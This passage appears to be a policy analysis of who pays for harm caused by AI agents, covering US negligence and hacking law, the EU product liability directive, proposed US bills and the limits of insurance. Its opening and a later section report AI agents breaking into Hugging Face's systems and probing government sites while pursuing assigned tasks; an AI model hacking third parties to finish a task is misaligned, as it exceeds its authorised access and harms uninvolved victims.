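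Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI took less care than it should have, that this caused the attack, and that the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability should not be too hard to show, because AI companies have themselves warned about such behaviour. Carelessness is harder to prove. LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled the agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks that they could not solve as intended. OpenAI could reply that developers have to run risky tests to discover what their models might do. Courts would look at what other developers do, but that is a weak guide if the whole industry is careless.

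The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. Negligence law mainly protects people and property, and many American courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as staff time or lost business, if nothing was physically damaged. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its servers by compromising them, and judges in different states might rule differently on this. The same issue would arise if a cyberattack closed thousands of businesses without physically damaging anything, and far more money would be at stake.

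American courts also impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but noted that courts rarely add to the list. Courts also tend not to apply the rule to a manufacturer after it has sold the dangerous object. That limit would not protect OpenAI here, because it had not sold its research model.

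The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a victim sue if it has lost at least $5,000, which Hugging Face almost certainly did. But the Act applies only to those who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI intended to run its agents, but presumably did not intend them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The Act also does not allow civil claims for negligent software design, which would be the most obvious alternative.

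Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The firm thinks this classification counts against AI companies, because they cannot blame a tool for what it did. But it can also help them. An employer must generally pay for the wrongs its employees commit at work, however carefully it supervised them. If an AI agent is only a tool, its victims cannot rely on that rule and have to prove that the company itself did something wrong.

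California passed a law in 2025 that bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But a victim suing under a hacking statute still has to prove what the company knew, so LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either knowingly or "in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the truth. Either should become easier to prove with each incident, because a developer whose agents have already broken into one company will find it hard to convince a court that it did not expect another break-in.

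The legal scholar Gabriel Weil warns that current law might hold nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is a bigger problem for criminal law and the hacking statutes than for negligence law, because a careless developer can be liable for negligence whatever it intended. Victims are most likely to go uncompensated if the developer took reasonable care, or if they cannot prove that it didn't.

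### When the developer and the deployer are different firms

Most agents work for the developer's customers. Suppose a retailer rents an agent and tells it to find cheaper goods, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to read its price list. The supplier could try several claims:

| Claim | Against the developer | Against the retailer (the deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It released the agent without reasonable testing or safeguards | It gave the agent too much access or too little supervision |
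| Product liability | The design was defective or the warnings inadequate, if the agent counts as a product | Usually none, because the retailer only used the agent |
| CFAA | Fails without intent, and the Act bars claims for negligent design | Fails without intent |

American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. A federal court in Florida took a different view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the court let her product claims go ahead because they concerned design features, such as the lack of an age check, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling only allowed the case to continue,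 and it would be of limited use to Hugging Face because product liability normally applies to something the maker has sold or released.

Developers are trying to settle who is liable by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. The supplier in the example never agreed to those terms, so it could still sue the developer. The developer might then use the contract to recover the money from the retailer, who knows much less about how the agent works. If the retailer had gone bankrupt, the developer would bear the loss.

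Eastland (2026) found in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who must pay for the damage AI agents cause or how careful developers must be. Courts may be slow to set more because most claims settle before judgment. Delangue's decision not to sue deprived other victims of a possible precedent.

### Australia's Medicare portal

The Australian government was the victim of another 2026 incident. Dickinson Wright's list of OpenAI's incidents includes one involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal contains health information. Reports also describe attempted break-ins at two US government agencies and more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website.

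Australia could bring claims in an American court much like Hugging Face's. The CFAA's definition of a person includes government bodies, and the Act covers some computers abroad, but Australia would also have to prove intent. A negligence claim might be harder for a government than for a company. Many American courts do not let governments recover the cost of public services, such as firefighting, from the person whose carelessness made them necessary. OpenAI could argue that this rule covers the time public investigators spend on a breach.

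Australia also has no treaty that requires the United States to pay. Canada could claim compensation from the Soviet Union for Cosmos 954 without proving fault because the satellite was a space object. The United States would owe Australia compensation for harm done by a private company's agents only if the United States had broken its own duty, such as a duty to supervise the company properly.

If such a breach exposed medical records, the people affected might have privacy claims against the developer, and against the government for failing to protect the records. The government would then be both a victim and a possible defendant, rather like India's after Bhopal, and might prefer a quick settlement to a trial that examined its own security.

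### The European Union's product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software and AI systems. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

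The directive also makes these things easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of the technology. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or authorised representative. A deployer is liable under the directive only if it substantially modifies the product, in which case the law treats it as the manufacturer.

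There is no cap on liability. The 1985 directive that the new one replaces allowed countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items at €70 million or more. But the new directive covers only some losses:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Any loss suffered by a company |
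| Damage to private property | Damage to property used only for work, or to the defective product itself |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Loss of data used for work |
| | Purely financial loss, or loss of privacy alone |

These exclusions would matter greatly in a large cyberattack. If a defective agent shut down a hospital, the families of patients who died could claim, but the hospital could not recover its lost income. Companies like Hugging Face can claim nothing under the directive and have to claim under national law instead.

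Manufacturers also have several defences. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market, which would probably protect a developer whose internal research model caused the harm. It can also argue that the defect did not exist at release, unless the defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, that was within its control. It is also not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can limit this defence.

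That last defence could matter more for AI than for most products, because even developers cannot predict everything a frontier model will do. A court would have to decide how specific the missing knowledge must be for the defence to apply. Developers know that agents sometimes break rules to complete a task. If that general knowledge rules out the defence, developers will rarely succeed with it. If the defence covers every behaviour that no test had revealed, developers could use it after the accidents that nobody expected.

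In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did. Claims by businesses, and most claims against deployers, therefore still depend on the separate laws of 27 countries.

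The product directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate injured people through new or existing national schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenues". A country could therefore create an industry fund to cover harm the company cannot pay for.

### The American proposals

The Trump administration's position is that existing liability law should apply to AI developers. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give them a liability exemption. He argued that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He also said that the developers were asking for an exemption as part of a plan to slow down. The plan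 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a "narrow waiver" for safety conversations within the industry, a much smaller request than immunity from accident victims' claims.

Bessent's refusal leaves the gaps in existing law unfilled. In September, six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. In October, a new White House task force told developers to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents but did not specify what would happen to a company that refused.

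Lawmakers and companies have proposed several changes:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard of fault | Cap or insurance duty | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent's position | Whoever is liable now | Existing law | None | Administration policy |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers who lose the shield | Recklessness or intent for "critical harms", if the developer meets the conditions | Complete shield, no insurance duty | State bill |
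| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and deployers | Lack of reasonable safeguards for developers, recklessness for deployers | None reported | Proposal in November 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Strict liability | None reported | Draft released in October |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Failure to take reasonable steps against catastrophic risks | None reported | Under negotiation in September |
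| Anthropic's draft | No liability rule reported | – | None reported | Offered to lawmakers in October |

The Illinois bill, which OpenAI backed, would protect frontier developers from claims over critical harms. These include accidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify for protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and transparency reports. The Hugging Face attack was too small to be a critical harm, so OpenAI would remain liable for it under ordinary law.

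Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals only with hacking, on 1 October. MeriTalk reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. This would create the kind of negligence claim that the CFAA now excludes. The bill calls deployers "operators" and would apply the CFAA to those who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could be liable as both developer and operator. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offenders.

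Two days earlier, Hawley had described a narrower bill that would have made developers liable for *reckless* design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A duty to provide reasonable safeguards is much easier for victims to use, because a developer can be careless without being reckless.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further by making developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Under the act, Hugging Face would not need to prove what OpenAI should have done differently.

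The Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating has a similar name to negligence law's duty of care but may work quite differently. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block unsafe releases. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. These terms would not necessarily let a victim sue. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

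The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Negligence is mostly state law, so an override broad enough to displace it without creating a new federal claim would amount to the exemption that Bessent opposes. A House draft from June avoids this problem by overriding state rules on developing AI models while preserving common-law claims, according to Hujber.

Anthropic's draft bill is meant to prevent accidents, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would let a federal judge suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Neither article mentions any change to victims'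 right to sue.

An earlier draft, proposed by Senator Marsha Blackburn in March 2026, deals more directly with disputes between developers and deployers. It would allow negligence and strict liability claims against developers. If a developer and a deployer had both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the full amount from either, as Stone (2026) explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*. This helps when one of the firms cannot pay a judgment. The draft would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability.

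None of these proposals appears to name anyone to pay for losses that the liable firm cannot cover. The Illinois bill removes a source of payment without creating a fund to replace it. The Hawley-Murphy bill adds prison terms and injunctions, and the CLAIM Act would let more victims win their cases, but victims under either would still collect from the liable company's assets. The reported terms of the Senate and Anthropic drafts include no compensation. Under Bessent's position, victims of a bankrupt developer would share its remaining assets unless Congress helped them afterwards.

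The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists both the Hawley-Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act among proposals the new Congress may consider. Trahan spent part of November reworking the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on safety audits and incident reporting, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump still opposes measures that might slow the industry. Democrats do not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto on their own.

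### Should developers have a shield?

The best argument for shielding developers from liability concerns misuse by third parties. A frontier model can have millions of users, and its developer cannot anticipate everything they will try. If a terrorist used one to make a weapon, a jury might easily decide in hindsight that one more safeguard would have been obvious. Careful developers with a lot to lose might withhold useful models, while poorer and more reckless ones kept releasing theirs. The Illinois bill offers developers certainty about their liability if they explain publicly how they manage the risks. And since no firm can pay more than it owns, victims of an enormous disaster would lose less compensation under a shield than it might seem.

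But vaccine manufacturers were leaving the market when Congress shielded them from liability, whereas AI developers have kept releasing models without a shield. Congress also created a compensation fund for vaccine victims. Victims of an AI disaster in Illinois would have no such fund, only published documents that might have made the accident less likely.

The bill's threshold also creates an odd incentive. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion meets the publication conditions and then carelessly, but not recklessly, releases a model that helps a criminal destroy property with a chemical weapon. The developer may have to pay for all of the damage if it comes to $900 million, but owes nothing if it comes to $2 billion, even though it could easily afford to pay. A liability cap of $1 billion would at least give it a reason to prevent the larger accident.

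### Should developers be strictly liable?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at a Senate hearing on 30 September to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The main argument for it is that victims lack the information they need to prove negligence. They have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, but the developer holds the records and employs many of the experts. Good practice also changes quickly, so a court may struggle to determine what counted as reasonable care two years earlier. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove a lack of care. Developers are also liable for accidents that happen despite proper care, so they have to consider those accidents when deciding whether to run a dangerous experiment.

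Strict liability would work well in a case like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI chose to run the agents and kept any benefit from the research. Hugging Face had no say in that decision, and its losses were probably well within what OpenAI could pay.

Strict liability is harder to defend when a customer or criminal contributed to the harm. If the developer always pays, deployers have less reason to supervise their agents. Congress could deal with this by keeping careless deployers liable too and letting developers recover damages from them. The right to recover from a criminal will usually be worthless, though, so developers would in effect insure everyone against misuse of their models.

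Another objection is that developers capture only part of the value of their work, for instance when a model helps to discover a medicine. If they have to pay for all the harm, they may do too little useful work. The same argument justifies protecting vaccine makers from liability. It is weaker for a developer that can charge its customers for most of the benefit, and a government that wants more medical research can pay for it without also subsidising careless cyber tests.

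Strict liability is also of limited use for the largest accidents because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a developer cannot pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to sell the cover.

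## What insurers will cover for AI developers

Nobody sells insurance policies large enough to cover an AI catastrophe, which would be an immediate problem for a law requiring developers to buy them. For now, most of the private money available to pay for a large AI accident is the developer's own. Businesses that use AI often have some cover without realising it, under older policies that insurers have begun to rewrite.

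### The limits on offer

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, sells a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, said in the report that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." He has a business interest in the demand for AI insurance, but he was admitting that his industry cannot meet it.

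Developers also hold standard corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a Financial Times report. Semafor notes that the figure is disputed. At the time, Anthropic was paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors from its own funds.

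These sums look small beside what insurers offer other dangerous industries, and tiny beside what a leading developer owns:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's highest limit for errors by AI models | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks, 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Private insurance for an American reactor site | $500 million |
| Shipowners' mutual cover for an oil spill | $1 billion |
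| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, September 2026 | $131.8 billion |

The last figure comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Munich Re's policy would add less than 0.05% to it. Anthropic then raised tens of billions more by selling shares to the public in November 2026. Like BP, it could pay for a very expensive accident without insurance.

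But much of this money has other claims on it. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. If an accident led customers to stop using its models, the company would lose revenue just as victims filed claims, and its suppliers would compete with victims for the remaining money. Insurance would be more useful then, because the insurer's money does not depend on the developer's survival.

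### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the registration statement for its share offering on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In it, the company acknowledges that its insurance may not be enough to cover misuse by third parties, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the exposure from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the filing. Anthropic also warns that some AI cover may be unavailable on reasonable terms "or at all", as quoted by National Law Review.

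Companies selling shares have a strong reason to disclose every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. The warning therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expects such losses. But because of it, investors knew they could lose money to accidents that insurers won't cover, and they still paid a high price for the shares.

OpenAI has published no equivalent. It filed a confidential draft registration statement in May 2026 but will not list its shares before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. American rules require it to publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

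### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to prepare tax returns, and the agent makes an expensive mistake. The firm's liability policy covers careless professional work but neither explicitly includes nor excludes losses caused by AI. Insurers call this *silent cover*. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way.

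Silent cover often benefits customers, who may get broad protection without paying extra, but it is dangerous for insurers, who have collected no premium for the risk and may not know how much of it they hold. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

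AI insurance has begun to follow the same path as cyber insurance. Older policies unintentionally covered some cyberattacks, insurers added exclusions as losses grew, and a separate market eventually developed. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering others for AI agents. By mid-year insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

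That count overstates how much cover has disappeared so far. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it but does not add it to anyone's policy. AIG and Chubb, two of the largest commercial insurers, can use Verisk's forms, and AIG says it adopts all such forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited and says customers should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data losses or professional services, which insurers could apply to AI claims.

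How much an exclusion covers can depend heavily on its wording. Excluding claims "for" AI errors is fairly narrow, while excluding claims "arising out of" AI output might rule out coverage for a loss in which AI played only a minor part. Insurers will also have trouble applying some exclusions. Econofact points out that it can be hard to prove whether AI was involved in a cyberattack or wrote the malicious software.

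Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to go elsewhere if their insurer imposes such exclusions. Studer did accept that AI agents create some "genuinely novel exposures". Marsh represents buyers, so it would prefer broad policies, but its warning about disputes is reasonable. If an insurer removes AI from a policy without offering a replacement, the customer bears the whole risk.

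Exclusions can also leave victims uncompensated. Some developers' contracts make business customers responsible for the AI's mistakes. If a small customer's insurer excludes those mistakes, an injured person may have a good claim against a firm that has neither the money nor the insurance to pay, and would then have to prove a case against the developer.

Policies written for AI fill only part of the gap. Some cover a model only if the customer has named it in advance and uses it for the declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain, a category that could include any frontier model. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude failures at the company that supplied the underlying model, because one failure could hit too many customers at once. A business could therefore buy AI insurance and still have no cover for the kind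 of failure most likely to become a catastrophe.

### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI accident costing $1 million. The insurer pays $100 million in an average year, and if the accidents are independent, it will almost never pay more than $150 million.

Now suppose the accidents come from faults in the underlying models. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. If the three have equal shares, each supplies about 2,700 of the insurer's customers. A bad update from one of them could cause 2,700 claims in the same week, totaling $2.7 billion.

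The average yearly loss would still be $100 million if each model had a 1% chance of such a fault. But the insurer would need 27 years' worth of average claims available immediately. More customers would not help, because they would depend on the same models, and the worst loss would grow along with the premiums.

Selling different kinds of policy would not necessarily spread an insurer's risk either. A fault in one model could lead to a data breach at a bank, bad advice from a law firm and an injury in a factory, and each would produce a claim under a different kind of policy. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause losses to accumulate across types of insurance. Trout and colleagues also worry that AI agents from different companies could set off failures in one another, which could spread losses even among firms that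 use different models.

Ordinary software has already caused losses of this kind. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, January 2026) puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion.

Past AI losses provide little guidance about such an event. RAND examined reported AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the policy forms that licensed insurers file with state regulators. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, and the lawsuits mainly concerned intellectual property. Both cost developers money, but they are almost no help in estimating how often an agent might shut down a hospital network. RAND's review of filings is also more informative about ordinary businesses than about frontier developers, because unusually large or strange risks often go to specialist insurers that do not have to file their forms.

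Even good data would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents at the end of a one-year policy could handle tasks eight times as long as those the insurer assessed at the start. They also argue that reliability has improved more slowly than capability, so the worst possible loss may be growing even as ordinary performance improves.

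### The $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could withstand an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and they expect governments to provide most of the money beyond that. Their estimate is consistent with Lewin-Smith's statement that no developer can buy billions in cover, because it applies to the whole market, with losses spread over many insurers and policies.

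The report's worst economic scenario starts with a disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage. Insurers then withdraw AI cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators react and investors pull their money out. Together these responses could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. The report's main precedent is insurers' withdrawal of terrorism cover after 2001.

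A recession could cause a loss of that size. If American output is $30 trillion a year, $3 trillion over five years is about 2% of the total. It is much less certain that a $100 billion accident would cause such a recession. The terrorism precedent gives only limited support, since the property lobby itself counted a little over $15 billion in delayed or cancelled projects in 2002. The effect of an AI disaster would depend on how much the economy relied on AI by then, and on whether businesses lost confidence in all AI or only in one company's model.

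The report's milder scenario uses a more explicit calculation, which starts with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will raise American output by up to 5.4% over ten years, or almost $2 trillion. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) lowered the Fund's score for how well prepared American institutions are for AI and reduced the gain in proportion, by about $200 billion, or a tenth. AIUC did not have the Fund's full model, so it had to assume that a small change in the score would produce a proportional change in output. It also attributed the difference to whether insurers do their job, although institutions could be badly prepared for many other reasons.

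AIUC sells services for insuring AI, and the report's lead author and three of his co-authors work there. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon and the risk-modelling firm Moody's Analytics, all of which could profit from a larger AI insurance market. The contributors also include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, academics and policy researchers, and most contributors did not endorse every claim. These interests are a reason to treat the scenario's size cautiously, particularly since the report uses the scenario to argue for more insurance and public support, but they do not make the scenario wrong.

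Most of the several trillion dollars would also fall outside any liability system. A developer might owe damages to a hospital that its agent shut down, but not to a builder who lost work because investors became nervous. The $100 billion is therefore the better measure of the losses that insurance and liability rules could divide, and a public backstop would affect the rest mainly by keeping insurance available.

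### Would insurance make developers safer?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more, make them pay part of each loss or refuse to cover them. These measures can help most where firms would otherwise take too little care.

Trout thinks frontier developers fit that description. They are racing for a huge market, and a developer that pays for safety research captures only part of the benefit because its competitors can use the results. A public backlash after one firm's disaster would hurt them all, but each would prefer that the others pay to prevent such disasters. An insurer covering the whole industry would gain from fewer accidents at any firm, so it would have more reason to fund the research.

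The case is strongest for accidents that hurt strangers. A developer already has a reason to improve a chatbot that gives bad answers, because its customers may leave. But Hugging Face was not paying OpenAI for the agents that attacked it, so it could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the sceptical case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout's summary of the critics' evidence, insurers have often failed to control moral hazard or to coordinate with one another, and have sold cover too cheaply to win customers. Some insurers have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since argued that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer.

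Current policies support sceptics who doubt that insurers will make AI developers safer. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion, and its insurer covers $50 million of it. Eliminating that risk would save society an average of $1 billion a year but save the insurer only $500,000, too little to justify expensive inspections. The insurer would also have little influence over the developer, because the premium would be small relative to the developer's revenue. At its third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion, Anthropic would take in enough to pay a $1 million annual premium in about eight minutes.

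Insurers may have more influence over small deployers, who can lose a contract if they are not insured. Some insurers already test AI products before covering them, which works as a kind of audit. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards customers claim to have are real. It adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things.

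Trout is more optimistic about cyber insurance. He says insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require basic protections, such as two-factor authentication. He also argues that AI is easier to test than a reactor because testers can attack a live system cheaply. That is true for everyday mistakes, but testing how often a model misquotes a price does not measure the chance that it will help someone build a weapon.

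If insurers can't tell safe developers from unsafe ones, Trout thinks premiums would still help by rising with the amount of AI a firm deploys. This would discourage excessive growth but would not reward a developer for adding safeguards. Premiums would also have to be far larger than today's to slow anyone down.

Trout uses nuclear power to argue that insurers can price disasters without much data. In the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report estimated 1 in 20,000. Trout says the insurers were roughly right. But they have only been shown to judge moderate accidents well. Their ability to judge catastrophes is untested, because no American reactor accident has used up even the first layer of insurance.

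Insurance can also make it harder to learn from accidents. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The investor David Sacks, who sits on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability for a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That might frighten executives into fixing problems, but it would also give them a reason to keep problems out of writing. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so that hiding carelessness would no longer save insurers money.

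Trout and the sceptics disagree less than they first appear to. He does not expect the present market to make developers safer, and thinks that doing so would take a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, that covers only the few largest developers and only for catastrophes. According to Trout, even the sceptics accept that such insurers can work, as nuclear insurers' inspections suggest. He completed this research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

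Without such an insurer, Trout expects the largest developers to use *captives*, subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. Google and Microsoft already have them, and in 2025 OpenAI was considering another form of self-insurance, using investors' money. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the money comes from the developer's group, and nobody outside the group has a reason to check how carefully the developer works.

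## Proposals for dividing catastrophic AI losses

Private insurers cannot cover an AI catastrophe, and no American law settles who would pay for damage beyond a developer's means. Several writers have proposed rules, but they disagree mostly about whether to cap what a developer owes and whether its rivals or the state should pay the rest.

### Trout's capped liability

Trout would adapt the American nuclear system to AI. His rules apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have caused one. Victims would then be able to claim as follows:

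1. The developer is strictly liable, and victims can sue nobody else.
2. The developer's compulsory insurance pays them, up to a legal cap.
3. The developer owes nothing above the cap. Trout expects government reinsurance or an indemnity to deal with losses that nobody can insure.

Trout suggests several possible criteria for a Critical AI Occurrence, such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and damage to critical infrastructure. Someone would still have to decide whether an accident met them. American nuclear law has a similar category, and regulators decided that even Three Mile Island did not belong in it. A fixed dollar threshold would leave officials less discretion, but it could not identify near misses, which cause no large loss.

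Making developers exclusively liable could let careless deployers escape responsibility. Trout relies on research finding that developers can usually prevent accidents most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous. Trout and colleagues add that exclusivity normally limits only whom victims may sue, so the developer could still recover money from a deployer at fault. The possibility of recovery gives deployers a reason to be careful, but it also brings back some of the litigation that exclusivity is supposed to prevent.

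Insurance would be compulsory partly because of the *winner's curse*, the tendency for the winner of an auction to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the leading AI developers may be the ones that most underestimate the dangers. An insurer would set their premiums using its own estimate of the risk.

The most practical objection is that insurers could not supply enough cover. Trout expects them to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, and thinks a cap would make them more willing to take part. But $200 billion of cover is probably far more than the whole market could bear. If the law required that much, frontier development would have to stop unless developers or the state supplied most of the money. In his later article, Trout also proposes barring developers from using captive insurers to meet the requirement.

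A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would also impose strict liability for catastrophes caused by frontier models, by treating the models as an ultra-hazardous activity. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) objects that strict liability can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, even if it makes AI safer, when the cost of insuring them against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth. This is a serious worry for customers, who would pay for a developer's insurance through its prices, but it matters less for third parties like Hugging Face, who buy nothing from the developer.

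### Would a cap above $200 billion buy more care?

Trout claims that a cap much greater than, for example, $200 billion would probably only make developers do less, not make them more careful. He argues that spending on safety against very rare disasters is likely to be inelastic, meaning that it responds little to the amount at stake, but he doesn't estimate how little.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The developer is fully insured up to its liability, at a fair premium that falls when it becomes safer.

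| | $200 billion cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium without the precaution | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly premium with it | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Most the developer would pay for the precaution | $1 billion | $5 billion |

The cap changes the developer's decision only if the precaution costs between $1 billion and $5 billion a year, because the developer would buy a cheaper one and forgo a more expensive one under either rule. Trout in effect assumes that few useful precautions fall in that range.

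This is plausible for extra testing staff or better monitoring, which cost far less than $1 billion, but much less plausible for delay. If delaying new models for more testing costs $3 billion a year in lost sales, a developer with a $200 billion cap will release them, even though the delay would save society an average of $5 billion. Trout might classify delay as doing less, not as taking more care. That would make his claim true but no longer a good argument for the cap, since doing less is sometimes the right response to a dangerous activity.

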